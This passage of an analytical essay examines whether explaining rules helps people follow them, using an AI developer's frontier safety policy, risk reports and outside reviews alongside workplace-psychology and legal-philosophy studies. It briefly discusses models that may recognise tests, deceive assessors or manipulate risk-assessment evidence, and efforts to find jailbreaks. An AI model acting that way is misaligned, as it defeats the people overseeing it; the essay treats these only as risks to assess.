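- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
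- publish the results, with review by at least one outside expert.

In the right-hand column, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its model would not make even a team backed by a powerful state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer should argue the same about malicious employees with the highest level of access, and Anthropic explicitly says that internal controls must restrain the chief executive too. The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

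Anthropic's plan consists mostly of actions, while the recommendation sets out conclusions that must be true, so the company could carry out the whole plan without being able to show that any of those conclusions held. Anthropic explains at length why it cannot commit to the recommendation alone, but it never argues that its plan would be enough.

None of the planned measures would necessarily slow the research either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process this threshold is supposed to detect. He added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed framework voluntarily.

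Anthropic's goal on jailbreaks shows how a rationale can reveal the limits of a target. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal as the company set it in February 2026. Anthropic explained that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate with its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. It therefore aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all the bounty's participants combined, and hoped this would help it stay ahead even of large teams working for governments. Anthropic said it had only "moderate confidence" of success.

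In October, Anthropic declared the goal complete, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. This met the goal as written, but Anthropic had started from the worry that bounty participants were not a good enough stand-in for more dangerous attackers. Readers who know this can ask how the system would compare with a government's team, whereas if they had seen only the target, they would probably have considered the matter closed.

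In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay its models in some situations. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind for its own, it will at least match their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy it but not necessarily a delay.

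The decision is harder when competitors have equally capable models and weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider it. This follows from its stated fear that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. The explanation at least makes it fairly easy to predict how Anthropic would apply the policy under pressure. The November announcement did not oblige Anthropic to delay unless it also had strong evidence about its competitors.

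### When the argument becomes part of the rule

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), relied on AI Safety Level Standards, fixed sets of technical and operational measures that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections. For future models, it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be needed. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

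Under the invented rule about 30 days of testing, the company complied by waiting 30 days, whatever anyone thought of the reason. The new standard instead requires a developer to give a good reason, so a company with excellent safeguards could still fall short if it could not show that they worked.

For each threshold, Anthropic states the conclusion that the developer has to support and the measures it will probably need. It also includes part of its reasoning in the definition of the danger. For example, a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons when it can functionally replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing them. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

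Another footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If staff instead compared each new model with the one before it, they might find a small difference every time and never notice that the total had become large. The fixed date prevents this, though Anthropic doesn't state that purpose.

Anthropic also explains why the standard of evidence should rise with automation. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to deceive people, assessors should consider whether the systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This reason helps assessors decide where to look for problems as well as how careful to be. It is relevant to Anthropic's own August report, which includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well catch errors that people have missed, but its approval would be weak evidence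 that AI systems are trustworthy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning models with goals or behaviour that their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it. Two are that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. The other two are that experiments with deliberately harmful training and the methods used to train the current models each make it somewhat unlikely.

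Dividing the argument into four claims lets a critic say exactly where it fails. Two findings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" can add up to "very unlikely", but only if they are reasonably independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behave well because they recognise a test, that could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the record of the earlier ones, and the four claims together would support less than they appear to.

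Anthropic concedes the main weakness of the standard, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation. Until then, Anthropic's chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy make the final judgment on its reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. In other cases, the company itself decides whether its own experts' argument is strong.

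### Outside judges of the reasoning

The policy requires outside review of the private version of a Risk Report if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and removes so much from the public version that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like it. Anthropic explains that it wants reviewers with incentives to be candid.

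Anthropic had begun such reviews before announcing that it had met the threshold. Assessments of many developers' published policies allow comparison between companies, but they can only show whether a document contains good reasons. METR examined whether nonpublic evidence supported one company's argument.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) then updated its review to anticipate changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR accepted the August report's conclusion that risk was low but disputed one step in the argument, the claim about the threshold. It could not have given such a precise verdict on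 a policy that contained only rules.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to Boston 25 News, although developers give it access to their models at no charge. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's review, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and to state whether its findings depended significantly on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

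Anthropic also describes employees as a check on redaction, since many of them see the unredacted reports and could object if the public version hid too much. Previously, everyone with regular clearance had to see the full text, but version 3.4 requires only that at least 200 people do. Anthropic's reason was that some information is both important to the assessment and extremely sensitive. Other cleared staff still receive a lightly redacted version. This may be a sensible tradeoff, but Anthropic does not explain why 200 readers are enough to check the redactions.

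Amodei favours a more intrusive arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic and five other companies signed in September 2026, advocated similar steps across the industry. Such an evaluator could compare the reason a company published with the reasons its managers gave one another at the time, which someone reading only the published policy cannot do.

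### How the explanations differ from those in professional codes

Professional codes mostly explain why a duty matters. The AMA, for example, explains to doctors why privacy matters and assumes that they can recognise a medical record. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, already know why a pandemic would be bad, but they may disagree about whether a model could help to start one. Its explanations therefore cover who the attackers are, what currently stops them and how to measure progress.

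Anthropic also explains its reservations more than a profession normally would. In three of its four rows, it describes what it expects to achieve, then says it cannot guarantee this because attackers adapt, models may learn to detect and manipulate tests, and no single company can vouch for the safety of very advanced AI. The AMA's code attaches no such qualification to the word "must". Williams and Freund thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though they worried that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

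The remaining moral questions get little attention. Anthropic promises to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why, but its policy gives no standard for making that judgment, such as how large a chance of catastrophe any benefit could outweigh. The Belmont Report's questions about consent and about who bears the burdens apply here too. Most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe are not Anthropic's customers, and the policy contains no principle for deciding how much risk the company may impose on them.

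## Whether stated reasons make people follow rules

Engineers who know Anthropic's policy well may still want to launch on schedule, but supporters of stated reasons expect them to hold back more often if they know what the rules are for. Workplace psychologists have tested parts of this idea since the 1980s, mostly with students, office workers and people facing bad news from their employer.

A stated reason can make someone follow a rule only if they notice the rule, remember what it requires, accept it, and act on it when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A reason might help at any of these steps. For example, it could make the rule seem more relevant and so easier to remember, or persuade them that the rule is fair. But people can forget rules they approve of and break rules they remember, so a reason that helps with one step may still not get them to follow the rule.

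### An experiment with a university code

*Does Ethics Code Design Matter?* (Weaver, 1995) tested two of these steps, memory and acceptance. Weaver gave 83 undergraduate business students a code of conduct containing 20 prohibitions, on matters such as cheating, drugs and unauthorised use of buildings. The code was fictional, but the students believed it came from a large university other than their own. Only the preamble varied between students.

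Half of the students read a preamble that gave a rationale for the code. The reasons were that the university had an educational mission, that misconduct would disrupt teaching, reduce the value of a degree and damage everyone's reputation, and that following the code would benefit students' welfare and character. Weaver mixed moral and self-interested reasons so that every student would find something relevant. The other half read a dull paragraph listing other places to look for university rules. Weaver also varied whether the preamble described sanctions, which ranged from a verbal reprimand to dismissal and prosecution. He randomly assigned students to the four resulting versions of the code.

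He then had students rate statements about the university on a five-point scale while they still had the code in front of them. Some statements measured procedural justice, which is people's sense that an organisation decides fairly and for good reasons, whatever the outcome. Others measured distributive justice, which is their sense that people get the outcomes they deserve. After handing the code back, the students answered ten questions about what was in it.

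| Preamble | Procedural justice | Distributive justice | Accuracy of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale, no sanctions | 3.00 | 3.29 | 4.00 |
| Sanctions only | 3.01 | 3.32 | 4.17 |
| Rationale only | 3.24 | 3.14 | 3.98 |
| Rationale and sanctions | 3.37 | 3.43 | 4.08 |

The rationale raised perceived procedural justice by about 0.3 points. If it had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 70 such experiments (p = 0.014). The rationale accounted for 7.5 percent of the variation in students' answers (R² = 0.075), and Weaver warned organisations not to expect a major improvement from adding one. This warning may be slightly too pessimistic, since 0.3 points is more than half the standard deviation among students who read the same preamble.

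The measure is a bigger problem. Three of the eight statements about procedural justice asked whether the university explains its decisions, communicates the basis for them and tries to justify them. A student who had just read an explanation could agree with all three without thinking the university any fairer. Those three statements could have produced the whole effect if each had risen by 0.8 points, which is possible. Weaver reported only the average of all eight, so his results don't show how much students' views on respect and dignity changed.

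The rationale did not improve students' memory of the rules (p = 0.738). Weaver had expected that students who saw why the code mattered to them would read it more carefully. His checks showed that they noticed the rationale, since they could reliably tell whether their preamble contained one. The most likely explanation is that the rationale was too general. One question asked whether the code banned all use of alcohol (it allowed exceptions), and another whether it expressly banned gambling (it didn't mention gambling). Knowing that misconduct lowers the value of a degree doesn't help with either question. A reason attached to the alcohol rule might have helped, but Weaver tested only a rationale in the preamble. He also tested memory right after the students had read the code, when their scores already averaged about four out of five. Employees who read a policy in their first week may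 need to remember it a year later, which is much harder.

Describing the sanctions had no detectable effect on any of the three measures. Weaver suggested that students may have assumed the university would punish offenders whether or not the code said so, and that people may respond to punishments they see rather than to promises of punishment. With only about 20 students per group, he could also have missed a modest effect. His result is therefore poor evidence that sanctions don't matter.

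Weaver also didn't measure whether anybody followed the rules. He had good reason not to, since people overstate their honesty in surveys, and an experiment that tempts them into misconduct is often unethical. He relied instead on other studies that linked a sense of procedural justice with trust in an organisation, commitment to it and conscientious work. He argued that people who think their employer is fair will probably also accept its code and comply with it.

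An effect can shrink a lot along such a chain. An effect that accounts for 7.5 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sense of fairness had a correlation of 0.3 with following the rules. If the preamble worked only by making the university seem fairer, its correlation with following the rules would be about 0.08 (0.27 × 0.3), and it would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in behaviour. A company might still think a paragraph worth writing if it could prevent one disastrous launch, but it should not expect to notice the difference from month to month.

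### Explaining unwelcome decisions

Far more research deals with explanations for particular decisions, such as a layoff, a pay cut or a refused request. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of this research. It describes how employees may value an explanation both as a sign that the people in charge respect them and as information about how the decision was made, which they often can't see for themselves.

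*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) combined results from 54 independent samples and reported strong effects. People who received explanations, or thought them adequate, judged decisions fairer, cooperated more, and were less inclined to retaliate or withdraw. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported in *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications* that retaliation fell by about 43 percent when employees received an adequate explanation for an unpleasant decision.

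This looks much more promising than Weaver's result, but the 43 percent doesn't mean that theft fell by that much, because "retaliation" in the meta-analysis covered anger, blame and stress as well as theft and complaints. Many field studies also relied on asking employees whether they had received an adequate explanation. An employee who likes her boss may rate both the explanation and the decision favorably, so the two ratings can be correlated even if the explanation had no effect. Experiments avoid this problem. In one that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, Bies and Shapiro gave MBA students accounts of a manager's questionable conduct and included an excuse for half the students. Those who read the excuse thought the manager was fairer.

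Accepting a decision is also different from following a rule. An employee can't refuse to be laid off, so her employer can hope, at most, that an explanation will keep her from retaliating. A rule about testing, by contrast, requires the same people to hold back repeatedly, often when they could plausibly get away with an exception.

The kind of explanation matters too. Shaw and colleagues found that excuses worked better than justifications. A manager making an excuse admits that something is bad but denies responsibility for it, while a manager offering a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right or served a higher goal. AI developers can rarely use excuses, because the rationale for a rule that a company chose for itself is nearly always a justification, such as "We test for 30 days because we found weaknesses in the fourth week." "We test for 30 days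 because the law makes us" would be an excuse, but a developer could truthfully say it only if such a law existed. Excuses can also make a manager seem weaker. In another experiment in the review, people who imagined a manager refusing their request found him more likeable if he shifted responsibility to others, but thought him a weaker leader.

Greenberg (1994), in *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, studied a rule closer to a safety policy, one that many people would dislike and have to keep following. The 732 clerical workers in his experiment heard different announcements of a ban on smoking at work. Some announcements gave much more information about why the ban was necessary, and some showed much more concern for how it would affect people. More information and more concern each made workers more willing to accept the ban, and the two together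 had a greater effect than either alone.

Greenberg's explanations concerned one rule, so they are closer to a rule-level rationale than Weaver's preamble was. His result also suggests that the amount of detail matters. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report the same pattern across several of Greenberg's experiments, in which people responded better to a thorough account of why and how a decision was reached than to a thinner one. On this evidence, a company would do better to tell staff about the weaknesses found in the fourth week of testing than to tell them it takes safety seriously. But Greenberg measured acceptance with a questionnaire immediately after the announcement, and a smoker could sincerely accept the ban then and still break it later that day.

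Two findings suggest that reasons help most when a rule is inconvenient. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 independent samples and found that procedural justice was more strongly linked to people's reactions when the outcome was bad for them. Shaw and colleagues found that explanations did more good after unfavourable outcomes. An engineer may follow the 30-day rule in a quiet month without caring where it came from, but she is more likely to ask whether the company had a good reason for it when it makes her miss a launch. These findings are probably the best support in the research for the claim that reasons help people follow burdensome rules, although they concern how people react to a burden more than whether they follow the rule.

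### Weak reasons and disbelieved reasons

Bobocel and Zdaniuk found that researchers generally agree that the effect of an explanation depends on how the listener judges it. Employees who find an explanation inadequate, or the person giving it insincere, may react worse than if they had heard no explanation.

Experiments suggest that a poor explanation or an empty courtesy can seem less fair than none. Bobocel and Farrell found that observers who received an inadequate excuse for a company's diversity policy thought the policy less fair than observers who received no explanation. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee found that people who received bad news with a polite message or an apology that had no substance saw more unfairness, and more intent to manipulate them, than people who received the bad news alone.

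These results count against the easiest way to add reasons to a safety policy, which is to write a warm sentence above each rule. "We care deeply about getting this right" gives an engineer nothing to assess except the company's sincerity, about which she may already have an opinion. The experiments tested messages about particular decisions, so a bland preamble to a policy may be useless rather than harmful. Still, a company that has no specific reason for a rule might do better to give none, or to admit that the number in the rule is a guess.

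A plausible reason could fail in the same way if the company actually chose 30 days to suit the testing firm's contract. The testers and whoever negotiated the contract know the real reason. Once the engineers find out, they have evidence that the company invents reasons, and they may start to doubt its explanations for other rules too. If the company had written "30 days is the shortest contract we could get, and we do not yet know whether it is long enough", the reason would have looked less impressive, but nobody could have exposed it as false.

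Whether people believe a stated reason also depends on things outside the text. Rousseau and Tijoriwala surveyed nurses in a hospital that was giving them more authority over their work. Nurses were more likely to believe management's explanation for the change if they trusted management or if their coworkers accepted the explanation. Cause and effect could run both ways, since a believable explanation may also build trust. Even so, the same rationale could persuade one developer's staff and irritate another's.

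Who delivers the reason may also matter. Employees who kept their jobs after a round of layoffs judged the process fairer if they had first heard about the layoffs from their own manager rather than from another source, such as the official announcement. The effect was stronger among those who already got on well with the manager. In a separate experiment, Shapiro and her colleagues found that the features of a good explanation, such as specific content, mattered more when people heard the explanation than when they read it. A safety policy is a written document. A team leader who spends five minutes describing what the testers found last time may improve compliance more than an appendix containing the same facts, although the appendix lets her team check what she says.

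A carefully written rationale may also fail under pressure. Bobocel and two colleagues have proposed that people weigh the quality of an explanation only when they have the motivation and ability to think it through, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as the number of arguments, the speaker's expertise and whether everyone else seems to agree. The proposal still needed testing when Bobocel and Zdaniuk wrote, but it makes sense. It complicates the finding that explanations matter more when the outcome is bad, because the night before a launch, the manager has a stronger motive than usual to examine the reason for the rule but less time to do it.

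### Whether codes change behaviour at all

Adding reasons to written codes can't achieve much if codes barely affect conduct, unless they fail because they lack reasons. Researchers disagree about how well codes work. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies and found that codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement of the code and support from top management. But according to *Effective, but not all the time* (Kotzian, Stöber and colleagues, 2021), a 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that having a code was associated with worse intentions and behaviour, while enforcement and a good ethical climate were associated with better ones.

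A negative relationship doesn't prove that codes make people behave badly. A company that has just had a scandal is likely to write a code, and researchers who then survey its staff will find both the code and the misconduct. A positive relationship doesn't prove that codes work either, because well-run companies may be more likely to have them. Both meta-analyses found that enforcement helps, so that result is easier to trust than either finding on codes alone.

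Codes may also work without anyone remembering them. Adams, Tashchian and Shore (2001), in *Codes of Ethics as Signals for Ethical Behavior*, compared 465 people whose companies had codes with 301 whose companies did not. Those with codes rated their managers, colleagues and themselves as more ethical, and felt more support for behaving ethically, even when they couldn't recall specific content. They may have worked for better companies, and they were reporting impressions rather than conduct. But if employees infer what sort of place they work in from the mere existence of a code, it can affect them even if they don't notice, remember and accept what it says. A rationale that nobody remembers could still contribute to their impression of the company, though so could superficial features such as the document's design.

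Kotzian and colleagues ran an experiment in which they kept a code's content the same and varied whether its tone was positive or negative and whether the company's executive board had signed it. The signature made the code more effective and the tone made no difference, which suggests that readers care who endorses a rule. Signing takes little effort, but it makes it a little more embarrassing for the board to ask for an exception later. The experiment did not vary the rationale, and it measured what people said they intended to do in various business situations, not what they did.

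Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, compared the effects of a company's code, punishment and colleagues' behaviour. In their scenarios, a new manager called Alex has to choose between three suppliers, one of which sends a gift. Some participants read that the company's code clearly required employees to return suppliers' gifts, while others read that it did not cover the matter. Punishment ranged from a verbal warning and some training to dismissal or prosecution. In his first 90 days, Alex had noticed that colleagues accepted or returned every gift, depending on the scenario. Participants estimated how likely Alex, or they themselves, would be to keep the supplier's gift.

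In the main experiment, with 374 participants, colleagues' behaviour had the strongest effect on people's intentions. When colleagues took gifts, a clear rule made participants less inclined to do the same only if it was combined with punishment. Punishment without a clear rule could backfire. Koetz and Hudson did not test whether giving a reason for the rule would have helped. Participants who learned how gifts distort the choice of supplier might have resisted their colleagues' example. But if a clear rule alone did not deter them, a company would be unwise to rely on an explanation to do so.

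Decent evidence supports the objection that sanctions and leadership matter more than stated reasons. But this is a reason for companies to enforce their rules, and hardly a reason to leave out the explanations. A company can punish violations, expect its managers to set an example and also explain the rule, and explaining takes the least effort of the three. Schell-Busey drew a similar conclusion from her results. Following the criminologist Braithwaite, she recommended that regulation rely mainly on persuasion and keep sanctions for cases that need a stronger deterrent.

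Sanctions also have a gap because senior managers rarely punish themselves. Before Enron collapsed, its directors waived parts of its code of ethics so that its chief financial officer could profit from transactions with the company. Schell-Busey notes that people dispute whether the waiver led to the misconduct. In 2002, Congress responded by requiring public companies to disclose whether they had granted such waivers to senior managers. If a company's leaders are pushing to release a model early, the threat of punishment from those same leaders will do little to stop it. A junior engineer who knows why the rule exists can at least object in specific terms, although the experiments above do not show how often anyone would.

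### Staff under pressure to release a model

None of these studies involved staff at an AI developer, so applying them to one takes some guesswork.

Memory is probably less of a problem for a developer than it was for Weaver's students. A developer releases a limited number of models and can put the 30-day requirement on a checklist that somebody must complete before each release. Nobody then has to remember the rule, so it matters little that a rationale doesn't help people remember it. Nobody has to notice that the rule applies either, at least for an ordinary public release. But a release checklist won't help with rules that come up at unpredictable times, such as when an engineer wants to copy a model's weights to another machine at midnight.

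Acceptance matters more, and AI staff are an unusually demanding audience. A clerical worker told about the dangers of smoke has to take most of the facts on trust, but an engineer may know more about a model's weaknesses than the person who wrote the policy. Good evidence should therefore persuade her more than it would an outsider. She is also better able to spot a bad argument, and the research on inadequate explanations suggests that giving one could then harm the company more than giving no reason.

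Another difference is that management wanted the ban in Greenberg's experiment and the smokers had to put up with it, whereas the executives who approve an AI company's safety policy may also set the launch date. When the policy and the schedule conflict, staff will probably look at what happened last time. If the company cut testing to 19 days for the previous model and promoted everyone involved, Koetz and Hudson's results suggest that this precedent will influence people more than any paragraph in the policy.

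The decision may also belong to a group. Weaver's students filled in their questionnaires individually, but a launch usually needs agreement from several people, and one determined objector may be enough to delay it. A small average effect on individuals could therefore understate the effect of giving a reason. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a shortened test when given only the rule, and an 8 percent chance when also given the reason. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one objection rises from about 40 percent to about 57 percent. But colleagues seldom decide independently, and if everyone takes a cue from the team leader, most of this gain disappears.

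A developer could learn more by experimenting with its own rules. It could randomly assign teams to see a rule with or without its reason, then count how often each group asked for an exception or broke the rule. The developer would not need to lure anyone into misconduct, because the temptations would arise in normal work.

Model releases are too rare to test whether stating the reason for a rule makes teams follow it more often. If teams asked for an exception 20 percent of the time under the bare rule and 15 percent of the time with the reason, a company would need roughly 900 decisions under each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. No developer releases 1,800 models, but its staff may well make that many decisions in a year about who can use a sensitive system, whether to log an experiment or where to store a copy of the weights.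 The developer has rules for those decisions too, so it could run the test on them instead.

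## How stated reasons change the way staff interpret rules

An engineer who intends to follow a rule still has to work out what it requires. When the rule's wording and purpose conflict, she has to decide which to follow, a choice legal philosophers have debated for decades.

### Why rules misfire

In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart accepted that people could dispute whether the rule covered bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. But he thought it plainly covered an ordinary car, and that people could see this without asking what the rule was for. Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule obviously allowed the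 memorial. He argued that people can tell the rule forbids cars and allows the memorial only because they have some purpose in mind, such as the safety of visitors.

Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why following a rule doesn't always serve its purpose. A rule covers a type of action, such as driving after drinking, because actions of that type often cause the harm its author wants to prevent. Schauer would call this rule overinclusive because it covers people who drive safely after a drink, and underinclusive because it misses people who drive dangerously when sober. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) gives the example of a man who bans shoes from his house to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule without dirtying the floor, while a guest who has just walked barefoot through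 mud dirties the floor without breaking the rule.

The invented rule about 30 days of outside testing can be too strict or too lax. Suppose the company wants to release a smaller, weaker version of a model that has already passed. The rule requires another 30 days, although the testers would probably find nothing new. Or suppose the testers have a model for the full 30 days, but on day 28 the company replaces the model's safeguards with a faster version. The release would meet the wording of the rule, although the testers have hardly tested the safeguards the public will get. Someone who knows only the wording might delay the weaker model and release the other one on time, while someone who also knows that serious weaknesses have turned up in the fourth week can see that the replacement is the more worrying case.

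### The case for following the words anyway

Schauer nevertheless defended following a rule's words, even in some cases where they give the wrong answer. As Struchiner and colleagues summarise his argument, applying the words takes less time and effort than looking for the best answer every time, and can produce fewer mistakes overall because people often misjudge cases when they decide each on its merits. Clear words also let people with different values predict what others will do, which even well-intentioned people need.

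A committee that considers each rule's purpose can do worse than one that refuses every exception if most requests are harmful. Suppose staff ask for 100 exceptions to a company's security rules, and only 10 of the requests are harmless. If the first committee classifies 80 percent of both the harmless and the harmful requests correctly, it will grant 8 harmless requests and 18 harmful ones. Refusing all 100 would cause 10 needless delays but let no harmful request through. If 90 of the 100 requests were harmless, the first committee would grant 72 harmless requests and only 2 harmful ones, and refusing everything would be much harder to defend.

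Stating the reason for a rule could improve or worsen these results. If it made the committee 95 percent accurate, the committee would grant 4 or 5 of the 90 harmful requests instead of 18. But staff who know the reason also know which arguments might persuade the committee, so they may ask for more exceptions and make harmful requests sound more convincing.

Another legal philosopher, Joseph Raz, gave a different account of why people should not keep reconsidering a rule. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he argued that a rule gives people both a reason to do what it says and an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones. The manager who wants to stop testing on day 19 because a competitor launches on Friday has a real reason to release the model. But whoever wrote the rule presumably knew that competitors launch products and chose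 30 days anyway, so the rule settles nothing if she weighs the competitor's launch again each time.

This suggests a stated reason can weaken a rule. If the manager disputes the evidence about the fourth week, even in good faith, she reopens the question the rule was meant to settle.

But Raz's theory doesn't require anyone to hide the reasons. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on some consideration, and people remain free to think about it. Raz also held that people should normally defer to an authority when deferring helps them act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgment would. An engineer who can't see the reasoning will find it hard to tell whether a rule deserves that deference. A company could also explain why it doesn't want the question reopened, for example by writing, "We fix the period in advance because we expect to judge badly in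 the week of a launch."

### How people judge cases where words and purpose part

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions about the park. Psychologists have since put similar cases to hundreds of people, usually telling them both the rule and its purpose.

Struchiner and colleagues asked 272 volunteers, most of them Brazilian, about a restaurant whose owner had banned dogs after one ran around barking. The volunteers read that the ban was meant to prevent nuisance to customers, and each then judged four of eight cases. Ninety percent said that a customer broke the rule by bringing in a dog so quiet that people could mistake it for a toy. Only 27 percent said the same of a robot dog, although volunteers thought it bothered other customers almost as much as a misbehaving real dog did. Most volunteers therefore followed the rule's wording even though they had been told its purpose.

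Volunteers rated the guide dog about as unlikely to bother customers as the quiet dog, and they were just as sure that it was a dog, yet only 48 percent said it broke the rule. The stated purpose can't explain this difference. Many volunteers probably made an exception because they thought a blind customer should be able to bring her dog, whatever the owner had intended. Staff at an AI developer might make a similar exception if a hospital urgently wanted a model that had not finished testing. They would learn from a rationale what the testing was meant to prevent, but not necessarily how to weigh that against the hospital's needs.

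The preference for a rule's words over its purpose also appeared with a wider range of rules. In a second experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. They said the rule had been broken about 62 percent of the time when someone broke only its words, and about 22 percent when someone defeated only its purpose. Volunteers with legal training showed the same pattern.

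People can agree that someone broke a rule and still think he should go unpunished. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 61 American adults to imagine they had parked across a painted line. They read that the rule existed to stop drivers obstructing other vehicles. When the car stuck out towards a wall, 87 percent said the parking was illegal but only 52 percent thought they should get a ticket. When it stuck out into another parking space, nearly all thought they should.

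In another of their experiments, with 60 people, knowing a rule's purpose could make participants more lenient or stricter than the rule itself. The rule allowed any car with a disabled licence plate to use a disabled parking space, and its stated purpose was to provide accessible parking for disabled people. Half the participants imagined that they were disabled but had borrowed a friend's car without the plate. Of these, 83 percent called the parking illegal, but 57 percent thought they deserved a ticket. The others imagined that they were not disabled but were driving a car with the plate. Of these, 23 percent called the parking illegal, but 33 percent thought they deserved a ticket. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 30 people.

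These experiments varied the conduct and kept the rule's purpose the same. Isolating the effect of the reason requires changing only the reason, which Bregant (2018) did in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment* with 99 children aged 4 to 10 at a science museum. The children watched a video about Timmy, whose school library let each child take home at most four books. Timmy took six because he wanted to give two to a sick friend. Half the children heard that the rule existed because more than four books would not fit into a backpack and might get lost or dirty. The others heard that it existed because there might not be enough books left for other children.

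All the children who heard the first reason said that Timmy had broken the rule and should miss recess. Of those who heard the second, 94 percent said he had broken the rule, but only 4 percent wanted to punish him. Changing the stated reason therefore greatly reduced how many children wanted to punish Timmy, even though nearly all still thought he had broken the rule.

It is less obvious that they were right to excuse him. Bregant assumed that Timmy respected the second purpose, because he kept only four books and another child would read the rest. But Timmy still left two fewer books on the shelf than the rule allowed, and another child at the library that afternoon might have wanted one. A manager who wants to release a model could similarly argue that a few trusted customers are "not really the public", and this would sound reasonable to people who like those customers.

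Timmy's kindness probably made him easier to forgive. In another of Bregant's experiments, Timmy's parents allowed dessert only on one night a week because they wanted him to be healthy. Timmy skipped dessert that night and ate it at a friend's house the next evening, so he still had only one dessert that week. Forty-two percent of the children thought he should get in trouble, compared with 79 percent when he ate dessert on both nights. Knowing the purpose still made children more lenient, but much less so when Timmy acted only in his own interest. The children were also less certain that he had broken the rule, perhaps because they wondered whether it applied at a friend's house.

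| Case | Did it break the words? | Did it defeat the purpose? | Said it broke the rule | Wanted a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet dog in a restaurant (Struchiner and colleagues) | Yes | No | 90% | Not asked |
| Robot dog in the same restaurant (Struchiner and colleagues) | No | Probably | 27% | Not asked |
| Car over the line, beside a wall (Garcia and colleagues) | Yes | No | 87% | 52% |
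| Disabled driver without the plate (Garcia and colleagues) | Yes | No | 83% | 57% |
| Non-disabled driver with the plate (Garcia and colleagues) | No | Yes | 23% | 33% |
| Six books, rule meant to leave enough for others (Bregant) | Yes | Arguably not | 94% | 4% |

Together, the experiments suggest that knowing a rule's purpose makes people both more lenient and stricter, but they forgive someone who harmlessly breaks the wording more readily than they condemn someone who exploits a gap in it. This imbalance is inconvenient for an AI developer, because its staff might learn to excuse a shortcut in testing more easily than they learn to object when a colleague replaces the safeguards on day 28.

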